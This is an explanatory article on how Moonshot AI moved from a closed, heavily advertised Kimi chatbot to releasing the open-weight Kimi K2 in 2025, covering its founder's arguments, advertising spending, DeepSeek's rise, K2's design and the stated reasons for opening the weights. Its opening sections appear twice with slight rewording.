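# Moonshot AI's turn from a closed Kimi chatbot to open-weight Kimi K2 in 2025

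## Moonshot AI's closed model and paid growth before 2025

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models and runs a chatbot called Kimi. In 2023 and 2024 it did not release its models for download, and it spent heavily on advertisements for Kimi, which was free to use. In 2025 it cut its advertising, and on 11 July it released a new model, Kimi K2, for anyone to download. Less than a year and a half earlier, its founder, Yang Zhilin, had publicly argued that a company with a leading model would be unwise to give it away.

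Yang was born in Guangdong in 1992. He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and worked at Google and Meta. He led the research on XLNet, a method of training language models. Other researchers have cited the XLNet paper more than 10,000 times, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. He founded Moonshot in March 2023 with three other Tsinghua graduates, one of them a former bandmate. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's own English name.

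When Kimi launched in October 2023, it stood out for its long context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. The limit was 200,000 Chinese characters, and an upgrade in March 2024 raised it to two million. People could upload dozens of documents and ask questions about them, or have Kimi sort a pile of CVs. The upgrade drew so many visitors that traffic quadrupled that month to 12.6 million visits, second in China only to the search company Baidu's chatbot, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's ERNIE Bot* (2024). Kimi soon lost its lead in long documents. According to Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty*, Alibaba and the browser maker 360 announced limits of ten million and five million characters less than a month later, and Baidu followed.

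### What "closed" meant

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer keeps the training data and much of the code private. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's app or its API, the paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Chinese companies and the press often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, and Yang did too. Strictly, an open-source model must also have a licence that doesn't restrict use and come with whatever people need to study and modify the system.

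Programmers could pay to use Moonshot's closed models. Fu dates the company's API for businesses to August 2024. Moonshot's *Platform Changelog* has entries for its developer platform from December 2024, and on 13 January 2025 the company added a model that could handle images. Moonshot charges by the token, a fragment of a word. In *Product Pricing*, a later price list, a million tokens of input cost between $0.20 and $2.00, depending on the length of the context window. The newsletter ChinaTalk wrote in *Kimi* that Moonshot had no products for businesses. That is an overstatement, given the API, but the company did focus on consumers. Yang told Tencent News in February 2024 that Moonshot had chosen consumers from its first day.

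### Yang's case for this strategy

Yang explained his thinking that month in two long interviews, the one with Tencent News and another with the technology publication Overseas Unicorn. Neither interviewer asked why Moonshot kept its weights private, so readers have to infer his reasons from his comments on users, money and other developers' open models. The resulting argument is more coherent than the one-line versions that circulated later.

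In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang said that developers had made most of their progress by scaling, which means adding computing power and data and enlarging the model. Every developer knew this method, and he saw the followers gradually catching up. Text to train on was running short. Data on which answers people prefer was even scarcer, and every developer needed it. Yang concluded that companies with many users would eventually gain the advantage, because conversations supply data for a better model and a better model attracts more users, a loop the industry calls a data flywheel. He thought Midjourney, an image generator, already showed signs of it. He therefore believed that a company that did not care enough about its users might never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can.

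He also believed that the lasting value of an AI product lay in personalisation. A capable enough model could keep a user's whole conversation history in its context window and tailor its answers to that history, without being retrained for each user. Long context therefore mattered to him for more than reading long reports. He told Tencent News that such a history could not be replicated, which would give someone with several years of it in Kimi a good reason to stay.

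None of that rules out publishing weights, since a company could give its model away and still run the most popular app. But Yang told Overseas Unicorn that the users of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, were so dispersed that it could get better only through improvements to the underlying model. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer learns little from what they do with it, so their use does little to improve the product.

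In its interview, Tencent News asked Yang whether a company building apps could use somebody else's open model. He replied that open models were behind closed ones and that this did not look temporary. Anyone could write an improvement to older open-source software and test it on an ordinary computer. Testing an improvement to a large model takes a great deal of computing power, and he thought many open contributions had never been tested that way. He said closed projects would attract the researchers and the money, and would end up ahead. If he had a leading model, he said in ChinaTalk's translation, "open-sourcing it would most likely be unreasonable", and it was "usually the laggards who might do that". He added that others might release a small model to stir up the market.

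Yang openly acknowledged a weakness in the timing. In early 2024 scaling still improved language models far more than user data did, and he observed that each new generation of models made data from earlier users less useful. The conversations Moonshot collected that year were therefore unlikely to be worth much by the time the flywheel was supposed to matter. The remark about laggards was conditional, too. Yang did not claim to have a leading model, since Moonshot had yet to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, though he expected it to do so soon. He was reasoning as the head of a company that meant to lead, and the advice would look different to a company that no longer expected to lead.

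### Buying users

Moonshot needed many users if they were to be its advantage, so it paid platforms to advertise Kimi, a common practice on the Chinese internet. The cost of acquiring a user was its advertising spending divided by the number of sign-ups. Its main platform was Bilibili, a video site whose audience is largely students and young professionals. Fu wrote that competitors could not match the prices Moonshot paid there, and one Bilibili creator who often took sponsored work said that only the shopping app Pinduoduo spent as freely. Fu saw the campaign as a way to buy training data as well as publicity, which fits Yang's reasoning. Rising traffic also helped Moonshot raise money from investors, which it spent on more advertising.

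Yan Junjie, the head of the rival start-up MiniMax, said in The Star's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* (2024) that Chinese AI companies advertised so much because their chatbots were technologically similar and hard to tell apart. American firms, he said, relied mostly on their products' capabilities for promotion. Competitors quickly copied Kimi's long context window, which suggests that he was right at least about Moonshot.

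Moonshot published no figures for its advertising spending, so the amount is uncertain. The best-documented estimate comes from AppGrowing, a marketing analytics firm, which put it at 150 million yuan for the third quarter of 2024. That was second among AI developers to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at 200 million. AppGrowing infers spending from its estimates of each platform's advertising income and each advertiser's placements, which it bases on earnings reports and outside measures of audience size and the price of a thousand views. It mentions no allowance for the discounts a large buyer might get, and offers the numbers "for reference" only. A person close to Moonshot told the reporter that the true amount was lower.

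*Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) puts Kimi's advertising spending for October 2024 alone at 199 million yuan, about US$28 million, which made it the sixteenth-biggest advertiser among apps in China. The article describes this as about a tenth of Pinduoduo's budget, but its own figure for Pinduoduo, 1.159 billion yuan, makes it about a sixth. It names no source for either amount and does not indicate whether they reflect list prices or actual payments. Compared with AppGrowing's estimate, 199 million yuan would mean that Moonshot had roughly quadrupled its monthly spending at the start of autumn. That is possible, but the two figures may also rest on different methods, so I would not infer a trend from them.

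## Moonshot AI's closed model and paid growth before 2025

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and runs a chatbot called Kimi. In 2023 and 2024 it did not release its models for download, and it spent heavily on advertisements for Kimi, which was free to use. In 2025 it cut the advertising and, on 11 July, published a new model, Kimi K2, for anyone to download. Less than a year and a half earlier, its founder, Yang Zhilin, had publicly argued that a company with a leading model would be unwise to give it away.

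Yang, born in Guangdong in 1992, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and worked at Google and Meta. He led the research on XLNet, a method of training language models, and the paper on it has more than 10,000 citations, according to The Wire China, a business magazine. He founded Moonshot in March 2023 with three other Tsinghua graduates, one of them a former bandmate. The company's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is Yang's own English name.

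When Kimi launched in October 2023, it stood out for its context window, the amount of text it could take in at once. The window held 200,000 Chinese characters at launch and two million after an upgrade in March 2024. People could upload dozens of documents and ask questions about them, or have Kimi sort a pile of CVs. The upgrade brought a surge in visits, which quadrupled that month to 12.6 million and put Kimi second in China to the chatbot of the search company Baidu, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's ERNIE Bot* (2024). Kimi soon lost its lead in long documents. According to Fu's *Subsidies Can't Buy Loyalty*, less than a month passed before Alibaba announced a limit of ten million characters and the browser maker 360 announced one of five million. Baidu followed.

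### What "closed" meant

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training until the model predicts text well. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the training data and much of the code private. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's app or its API, the paid interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Chinese companies and the press often say "open source" when they mean open-weight, and Yang did too. Strictly, open source also requires a licence without restrictions on use and whatever people need to study and modify the system.

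Programmers could pay to use Moonshot's closed models. Fu dates an API for businesses to August 2024. Moonshot AI's *Platform Changelog* has entries for its developer platform from December 2024, and on 13 January 2025 the company added a model that could handle images. Moonshot charges by the token, a fragment of a word. In its *Product Pricing*, a later price list, a million tokens of input cost between $0.20 and $2.00, depending on the length of the context window. The company's main focus was consumers, and Yang told Tencent News in February 2024 that Moonshot had chosen them from its first day. ChinaTalk's *Kimi*, a newsletter profile of the company, overstates this focus by saying that Moonshot offered nothing to businesses, since they could use the API.

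### Yang's case for the strategy

Yang explained his thinking that month in two long interviews, the one with Tencent News and another with the technology publication Overseas Unicorn. Neither interviewer asked why Moonshot kept its weights private, so readers have to infer his reasons from what he said about users, money and other developers' open models.

In ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translation of the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang said developers had made most of their progress by scaling, which means adding computing power and data and enlarging the model. Everyone knew this method, and he saw the followers gradually catching up. Meanwhile, training text was running short, and data on which answers people prefer, which every developer needed, was even scarcer. Yang concluded that companies with many users would eventually gain the advantage, because conversations supply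 data for a better model and a better model attracts more users. The industry calls this loop a data flywheel. He thought the image generator Midjourney already showed signs of it. A company that did not care enough about its users might therefore never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do whatever people can.

He also believed that the lasting value of an AI product lay in personalisation. A sufficiently capable model could keep a user's whole conversation history in its context window and tailor its answers to it, without retraining for each user. Long context therefore mattered to him for more than reading long reports. He told Tencent News that nobody could replicate such a history, and a user with several years of it in Kimi would have a good reason to stay.

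A company could publish its model's weights and still run the most popular app, but it would learn little from people who ran the model on their own machines. Yang made a related point to Overseas Unicorn about Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. He said its users were so dispersed that it could get better only through improvements to the underlying model.

Yang made the argument about talent and capital in the Tencent News interview, when asked whether a company building apps could just use somebody else's open model. He replied that open models were behind closed ones and that this did not look temporary. Anyone could write an improvement to older open-source software and test it on an ordinary computer, but testing an improvement to a large model takes a great deal of computing power. He thought many open contributions had never been tested this way. He expected closed projects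 to attract the researchers and the money, and to end up ahead. If he had a leading model, he said in ChinaTalk's translation, "open-sourcing it would most likely be unreasonable", and it was "usually the laggards who might do that". He added that others might release a small model to disrupt the market.

Yang openly acknowledged a weakness in the timing. In early 2024 scaling still improved language models far more than user data did, and he observed that each new generation of models made data from earlier users less useful. The conversations Moonshot collected that year were therefore unlikely to be of much use by the time user data was supposed to matter most. His remark about laggards was also conditional. He was reasoning as the head of a company that intended to lead, but he did not claim that it already had a leading model. Moonshot had yet to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model,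 though he expected it to do so soon.

### Buying users

Moonshot needed many users if they were going to be its advantage, so it paid platforms to advertise Kimi. This method, known as user acquisition, was familiar on the Chinese internet. The cost per user was the advertising spending divided by the number of sign-ups. Moonshot's main platform was Bilibili, a video site that draws many students and young professionals. Competitors struggled to match the prices Moonshot paid there, Fu wrote, and one Bilibili creator who often took sponsored work had seen only the shopping app Pinduoduo spend as freely. Fu thought the campaign bought training data as well as publicity, which fits Yang's reasoning. Rising traffic also impressed investors, whose money then paid for more advertising.

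Yan Junjie, the head of the rival start-up MiniMax, said in The Star's *Chinese AI firms are splurging on ads* (2024) that Chinese AI companies advertised so much because their technology was too similar to set their chatbots apart. American firms, he said, relied mostly on their products' capabilities to attract users. Competitors quickly copied Kimi's long context window, which suggests that he was at least partly right.

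Moonshot published no figures for its advertising spending, so the amount is uncertain. The best-documented estimate comes from AppGrowing, a marketing analytics firm, which put it at 150 million yuan for the third quarter of 2024, against 200 million for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AppGrowing uses earnings reports and outside measures of audience size and of what advertisers pay per thousand views to estimate a platform's advertising income and an advertiser's placements, then infers the spending from those estimates. It does not work from invoices, and it mentions no allowance for the discounts a large buyer might get. It offers the numbers "for reference" only. A person close to Moonshot told a reporter that the true amount was lower.

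*Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives a much larger figure for October 2024 alone, 199 million yuan (about US$28 million), which made Kimi the sixteenth-biggest advertiser among apps in China. The article puts this at about a tenth of Pinduoduo's budget, but its own figure for Pinduoduo is 1.159 billion yuan, which makes it about a sixth. It cites no source for either amount and doesn't specify whether they are list prices or actual payments. If this figure and AppGrowing's estimate were both accurate, Moonshot would have roughly quadrupled its monthly spending at the start of the autumn. That is possible, but the two figures may rest on different methods.

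Fu also relayed two reported costs per user, which are even rougher. Industry investors put the cost at 12 to 13 yuan, at a time when Kimi's promotion cost at least 200,000 yuan a day. (Fu dates this to the beginning of 2023, before Moonshot existed, so early 2024 seems likelier.) Press reports later gave at least 30 yuan for each registered user on Bilibili. At 30 yuan per user, 199 million yuan buys about 6.6 million users. At 10 yuan, slightly below the lowest reported figure, it buys about 20 million.

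In *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*, Peng reported data from the research firm QuestMobile showing that Kimi's monthly active users (people who used it at least once in the month) rose from 4.6 million in June 2024 to around 22 million in November, a gain of about 17 million. The two spending estimates for July to October add up to 349 million yuan, or about 20 yuan for each user gained, which falls inside the reported range. This rough calculation leaves out November's advertising and treats people who found Kimi on their own as if Moonshot had paid for them. Still, it makes the lowest reported figure, 12 yuan per user, hard to believe for October, because that month's spending would then have brought in nearly as many people as Kimi gained in all five months, unless most of them left again.

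Moonshot reported a higher number, 36 million monthly users in October. In *China's Moonshot AI Scales Back Overseas Operations, Report Says*, Zhang gave just over 10 million for the same month. Nobody has reconciled the three figures, but part of the gap may come from what each party counted, since QuestMobile tracked apps and the company gave a single total for Kimi.

### Revenue, investors and retention

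Kimi had no subscription, and its users paid almost nothing. Moonshot tried a tipping feature that let users give 5.2 to 399 yuan for priority at busy times, but Fu thought this was more like research on willingness to pay than a business model. Moonshot also earned an unknown amount in API fees. Yang expected AI companies to eventually charge by the task and sell advertising, though in 2024 Moonshot only bought advertisements.

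The money came from investors. Yang told Tencent News that two rounds in 2023 had raised nearly two billion yuan. Alibaba then invested about US$0.8 billion for roughly 36% of the company, according to Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). This was part of a round of about US$1 billion that closed in February 2024. In August, backers including Tencent invested another US$300 million at a valuation of US$3.3 billion. Fu cites a report by Sina Technology that Moonshot had to keep US$600 million of Alibaba's investment in escrow for Alibaba's cloud computing services. If so, the rest of that investment would have covered about seven months of advertising at October's rate, provided Moonshot spent it on nothing else.

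ByteDance could keep this up longer, and it owned the places where people saw advertisements. Industry insiders told Fu that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had for a time all but barred advertising for chatbots other than ByteDance's own Doubao. ByteDance also bought the search term "Kimi" on Bilibili, so that people searching for Kimi would find Doubao. By November, Doubao had 56 million monthly users by QuestMobile's count, more than twice as many as Kimi.

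The campaign also annoyed users of Bilibili and Kuaishou, another video platform, who complained about the endless Kimi advertisements in their feeds, ChinaTalk reported. Many of the people who tried Kimi did not stay long or return often. Fu cites figures for July 2024 of 24.05 million visits by 3.99 million visitors, or about six visits each, which is few for a product meant to accumulate years of a person's conversations. Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies had also spent heavily to attract customers, but they could withdraw their subsidies once customers had formed a habit, and Fu doubted that Kimi's users had formed one.

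By the autumn Yang was describing the problem in similar terms. Sun (2024), in *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs*, noted doubts about Moonshot's marketing costs and quoted him calling retention "crucial". In November he told journalists that keeping users was the company's core mission, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. He still saw a need for "proper marketing", balanced against organic growth, meaning users who arrive without an advertisement, but he said retention depended directly on how mature and capable the model was. On that view, Moonshot needed a better model to stop users from leaving. It cut most of its advertising three months later.

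## The change of strategy between January and July 2025

DeepSeek, the AI subsidiary of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, launched a free chatbot app on 11 January 2025. Nine days later it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 cost far less to run than o1, OpenAI's equivalent, and the app spread without paid promotion. The app reached 35 million daily active users within a few weeks, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*, a summary of reporting by the Chinese outlet Jiemian. Kimi had reached only the low tens of millions after more than a year of heavy spending.

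Other counts make the DeepSeek figure plausible. TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025) gives about 22 million daily users some 20 days after the launch, and VnExpress' *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT in new monthly visits* cites QuestMobile data that put the total above 30 million by early February. The Kimi figure looks too high. Even ten million daily users would be nearly half of QuestMobile's monthly count for November. Moonshot's own monthly total is higher, but if users averaged about six visits a month, as recorded in July 2024, it would still come to only about seven million a day.

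The comparison also mixes markets, since DeepSeek's total was worldwide. The tracking website Aicpb.com estimated that the app averaged 22.2 million daily users in January, and KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* adds that 70% of its users were outside China. If that share held for daily use, DeepSeek had fewer than seven million daily users in China that month, perhaps about as many as Kimi. But it had gained them in under three weeks without buying any advertising.

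### The advertising cuts

Outlets including TMTPost, in *Moonshot AI Slashes Marketing Budget Amid DeepSeek Competition* (2025), reported on 18 February that Moonshot was cutting its marketing budget. According to Pandaily, Moonshot paused its placements on several Android channels and ended its partnerships with third-party advertising platforms. Nobody named the channels or platforms, or gave a figure for the saving. Google's app store does not operate in China, where Android users get their apps from stores run by phone makers and internet companies, so "channels" probably means paid placement in those stores.

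It is also unclear how final the decision was. zhangxinyue described it the next day as a temporary halt, and Moonshot made no public comment in February. By July, ChinaTalk wrote that Moonshot had eliminated most of its placements on third-party platforms. The safest reading is that Moonshot suspended the Android placements, dropped the outside platforms and may have kept some advertising going.

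Internally, Moonshot attributed the cuts to "external factors and internal strategic changes". Jiemian's source said that DeepSeek's success had spurred the team on, and that after reviewing the situation it had decided to concentrate on state-of-the-art base models, the general models from which a developer builds its chatbots and other products. According to the source, Moonshot might retrain its base model from scratch. It would still develop some applications, possibly including a research assistant like OpenAI's Deep Research, released that month. ChinaTalk also linked the cuts to a shift of resources towards the underlying model.

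The people who spoke to zhangxinyue gave a different reason. They said the excitement over DeepSeek had made people curious about AI products in general and brought Kimi new users for free, so it had less need to pay for them. Both accounts could be true, since gaining users for free would have made it easier to move money from advertising to research.

However, unpaid growth alone is a weak explanation. Moonshot was one of six start-ups that the Chinese press called the "little tigers" of large models, and zhangxinyue reported that four of the others, Baichuan, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, had also cut or paused their advertising, while StepAI had not. A wave of curiosity might have helped all of them at once, but DeepSeek had also just overtaken them without advertising, which would have given each company a reason to doubt its marketing whether or not its own app was growing.

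Tencent, one of Moonshot's investors, instead sharply increased advertising for its chatbot Yuanbao from 15 February and promoted it across nearly all of its own products, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent Boosts Paid Ads for AI Assistant App*. Yuanbao soon passed both Doubao and Kimi in downloads. Tencent had also quickly built DeepSeek's models into its products. Yang had not expected open models to become good enough for that. Moonshot now faced a competitor with plenty of its own advertising space and a strong open model that it had not had to train.

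It is unclear whether Moonshot was also short of money. Pandaily put its cash reserves at close to 10 billion yuan, but seems to have taken the 11 billion yuan or more that the company had raised and subtracted only the roughly US$200 million that came as computing vouchers. The estimate leaves out nearly two years of spending on salaries, computing and advertising, so the real amount must have been lower.

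Kimi fell from third among Chinese AI apps by monthly active users in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot AI releases open-source model to reclaim market position* (2025), which cites rankings from Aicpb.com. DeepSeek's app did not exist in August 2024, so its arrival accounts for one of the four places. The rankings don't show how much of the fall came from the cuts and how much from stronger competition, and an app can fall in the rankings while its audience grows. Still, if free users had replaced the paid ones, they had not come fast enough for Kimi to keep up with its rivals.

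### The small models that came first

Moonshot published the weights of a small model, Moonlight, on 24 February, six days after the news of the cuts. Six days is too short to train and document a model, so the work had begun before the cuts became public. Moonlight was mainly a test of Muon, a new optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training text. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) showed that Muon could work on larger models than before. It needed only about 52% of the computation that AdamW, the usual optimizer, took to reach the same performance.

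Moonlight has 16 billion weights, of which it uses three billion at a time. Moonshot released the code for Muon along with a base version of Moonlight, a chat version and several snapshots from the middle of training, which other researchers could use to study how the model developed. In a note for developers, *Muon 优化器的首次大规模训练实践* (2025), Moonshot also disclosed that Moonlight had the same architecture as V3, the general model DeepSeek released shortly before R1.

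Moonshot released more small models in April. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) of 10 April introduced a model that handles images as well as text and uses only 2.8 billion weights at a time, and an audio model, Kimi-Audio-7B, came out the same month. On 16 June, Moonshot released Kimi-Dev-72B, a larger model for fixing software bugs. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi-Dev* (2025), the company started with Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Moonshot's biggest investor. It then trained the model further on about 150 billion tokens, including material from millions of bug reports and code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

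Moonshot had therefore been publishing weights for almost five months before K2, so the turn was less abrupt than the July headlines suggested. But these releases were consistent with Yang's 2024 remarks, in which he had made an exception for small models. None of them was Moonshot's best general model, whereas K2 was, at least among its models that answer without extended reasoning. K2 was also 65 times the size of Moonlight. Su Jianlin, a Moonshot engineer who had worked on Moonlight, called K2 "our first open-source large-scale model" in a post that ChinaTalk translated.

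### Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025. Some reports give 16 July, but the programmer Simon Willison described his first test of it on the 11th in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025). The files totalled 959 gigabytes, and he thought K2 might be the largest open-weight model yet.

Moonshot offered K2 in two versions. According to Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, K2-Base was for researchers and developers who wanted to train the model further, and K2-Instruct was for people who wanted a model ready for chat and agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that use tools. Anyone could also use K2 for free in the Kimi app.

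K2 has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them on any one token, because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 384 sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token, along with one shared expert that is always on. The computation for each token is therefore closer to that of a 32-billion-weight model, but all the experts must be kept in memory because the next token may use different ones.

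Much of this design came from DeepSeek V3. K2 has the same number of layers and chooses the same number of experts. It also uses V3's multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed record of the earlier text. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, the technical report that followed on 28 July, set the two designs side by side:

| | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
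| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Experts divided into groups | yes | no |

Moonshot added experts because small-scale experiments had shown that a larger pool improved the model even when the number used for each token stayed the same. To reach a given level of accuracy, a model with V3's ratio of 32 total experts to each active one needed 1.15 times as much training computation as a model with a ratio of 48.

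Moonshot kept K2 at 64 attention heads, the parts of the model that relate each token to the text before it. Agents often work through long texts, and doubling the heads to 128 would have increased the computation needed to run K2 on a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. In tests, doubling them reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

Liu Shaowei, another Moonshot engineer, explained in a post translated by ChinaTalk that the company had not designed its own architecture because none of the alternatives it tried clearly beat V3. K2 already involved two big unknowns, its size and the Muon optimizer, and the team did not want to add a third. Yang's old complaint about untested open contributions did not apply to V3, which DeepSeek had already tested at large scale.

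Muon caused problems at scale. In a trial with a 53-billion-weight model, the attention scores, which set how strongly one token influences another, climbed past 1,000, a level at which training can break down. The Kimi Team set a ceiling of 100. Whenever the largest score *S* in an attention head exceeded it, they scaled down the two sets of weights that produce the score, in the basic case multiplying each by √(100/*S*), which brought the score back to 100. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error.

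K2's training for agentic work made little use of the data flywheel that Yang had counted on, because Moonshot generated much of the data itself. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. It then created thousands of agents, each with a set of these tools, and gave the agents tasks with written criteria for success. Other models played the users and simulated the tools' responses. Another model judged the results, and Moonshot kept only the successful attempts. For programming, the company ran real code and checked whether it passed the tests. Kimi's users may have supplied some of Moonshot's in-house data on which answers people prefer, but K2 did not learn tool use from their activity.

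At launch K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for a model to fix. In Moonshot's comparison, DeepSeek V3 scored 38.8%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 54.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 72.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming problems, K2 had the highest score in the group at 53.7%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 47.4% and V3 at 46.9%. Moonshot compared K2 only with models answering without extended reasoning, which excluded R1.

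Moonshot released K2 under a modified MIT licence. The standard licence lets people use, change and sell software with hardly any conditions, but Moonshot added a requirement that any commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than US$20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface. Because of this clause, Willison called K2 open-weight but not open source. Few chatbots had enough users to exceed the first threshold. In Aicpb.com's count for January, which covered only apps, ChatGPT had 349 million monthly users and Doubao, the next largest, had 79 million.

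The licence required no payment, so other companies could run K2 on their own servers and sell access to it in competition with Moonshot's API. Moonshot restricted this a year later with the licence for Kimi K3, which requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

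## Why Moonshot released the weights

Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, gave the fullest explanation of the company's decision to release K2's weights in a July 2025 post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. He did not claim to speak for the founders. ChinaTalk, which translated parts of his post, found no updated statement from Yang on open models at the time.

### Wong's three reasons

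Wong acknowledged that Moonshot wanted recognition, and wrote that a closed K2 would have received much less attention and discussion. He added that a closed K2 might even have been criticized despite performing well, as Grok 4 had been, according to a machine translation of the post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4, a closed model, two days before K2. The comparison is poor because xAI was also facing outrage that week over antisemitic posts by its chatbot.

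He also wanted help from outside developers. Within 24 hours of the release, they had adapted K2 to MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and compressed it to four bits per weight, which roughly halves its size. Wong said Moonshot did not have the people to do this itself. In 2024, Yang had doubted that outsiders could improve large models, since few could afford to test their ideas. That objection hardly applies here, because a developer can check a compressed model by running it, without training anything. But this work doesn't prove Yang wrong, because it makes K2 easier to use without making it more capable.

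Wong gave the most weight to discipline. He argued that people who use a closed chatbot have no idea how many models or what workflows produce its answers. He had heard rumours that some large companies ran dozens of models behind one chat window, sorting requests into hundreds of categories and handling them with countless workflows. These companies supposedly called this a "mixture of experts", a term that properly describes a single model such as K2. Wong conceded that the approach was natural for a company that put its app first, and much cheaper than making one model good at everything, but he did not think AGI should look like that. He also thought a start-up that worked this way would neglect its model and still lose to large companies, which had product managers "polishing every button".

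A company that publishes its weights can't rely on such workflows for its reputation. Outsiders can run the model without the company's app, and they won't be able to reproduce the reported results if those came from the surrounding software. The company therefore has to improve the model itself, which Wong believed it needed to do anyway to reach AGI.

Yang had favoured a different standard. When Tencent News asked him in 2024 why Moonshot did not publish rankings of its models, he called the pursuit of benchmark scores meaningless and said that users should vote, according to the translation *Interviews with Moonshot AI’s CEO, Yang Zhilin*. Wong wanted results that other developers could reproduce, but reproducible scores can still mislead. After Moonshot released the reasoning model K2 Thinking in November 2025, some users complained that it did not live up to its leaderboard rankings,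 according to *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025).

Moonshot had decided to concentrate on its base models by February 2025, five months before K2. Publishing the weights would have made that decision harder to abandon, so the discipline of an open release better explains how Moonshot kept its focus than why it changed direction.

### What Yang has said since

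On 11 November 2025, Yang said in a Reddit Q&A that Moonshot would keep its open-source strategy. Lv listed that strategy, new model architectures and cost control among the ways Moonshot hoped to set itself apart from competitors.

In a keynote on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing, Yang said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a standard, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026). He said hardware makers often had to run open models to demonstrate improvements in their products. This is an advantage of openness, since a chip maker can test an open model on its own hardware without the developer's cooperation.

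Moonshot's founder made an economic argument in an interview, China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He expected competition to shift from algorithms to "token factories", the infrastructure that produces a model's output, as models became equally capable. Energy costs and computing capacity would then determine who led. He predicted that if open models matched closed ones, they could come to dominate because more developers could build on them and more companies could distribute them. Closed models would keep a share of the market, but open ones might produce more tokens in total and therefore more economic value.

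That total would include tokens sold by companies other than Moonshot. Yang's argument is a good reason to expect open models to spread, but a developer benefits financially only if it captures some of the value, for instance through its own API or payments from companies that host its model.

In *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation*, a later article based on an interview with the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, Yang described Chinese open models as a path distinct from closed systems and well suited to worldwide adoption. He also reported strong growth in Kimi's paid API use. These statements are sincere enough as company strategy, but they are weak evidence of what persuaded him to release the weights in 2025, because he made them in state media and at a state-backed event, where praise for open models suited official policy.

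### Attention, precedent and computing power

Many observers thought Moonshot simply needed to be noticed again. Chen reported at the launch that the company was looking for "fresh attention" in the global market. Moonshot had cut its advertising, Kimi was falling in the rankings, and an open release was a cheap way to reach developers abroad who had never seen a Kimi advertisement. Wong largely concedes this in his first reason. He also wrote that DeepSeek had shown that capability is "the best form of advertisement".

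Moonshot needed attention from potential employees as well as users. Liu (2026), an independent writer who spent 100 hours inside the company for the Chinese magazine Renwu, reported that almost every question at its annual meeting in March 2025 was about DeepSeek. Recruiters asked what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek and wanted to know why they should choose Kimi. Yang had expected closed projects to attract the best researchers, but DeepSeek, an open project, was now competing with him for them.

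Su Jianlin, the engineer who had worked on Moonlight, explained that Moonshot had been looking for alternatives to DeepSeek's attention design, but chose the same design to "pay tribute to DeepSeek" because K2 would be its first large open model. If Su remembered the order of events correctly, Moonshot had decided to publish K2 before it settled the architecture, and so before the main training run, which means the release was not a last-minute response to Kimi's decline.

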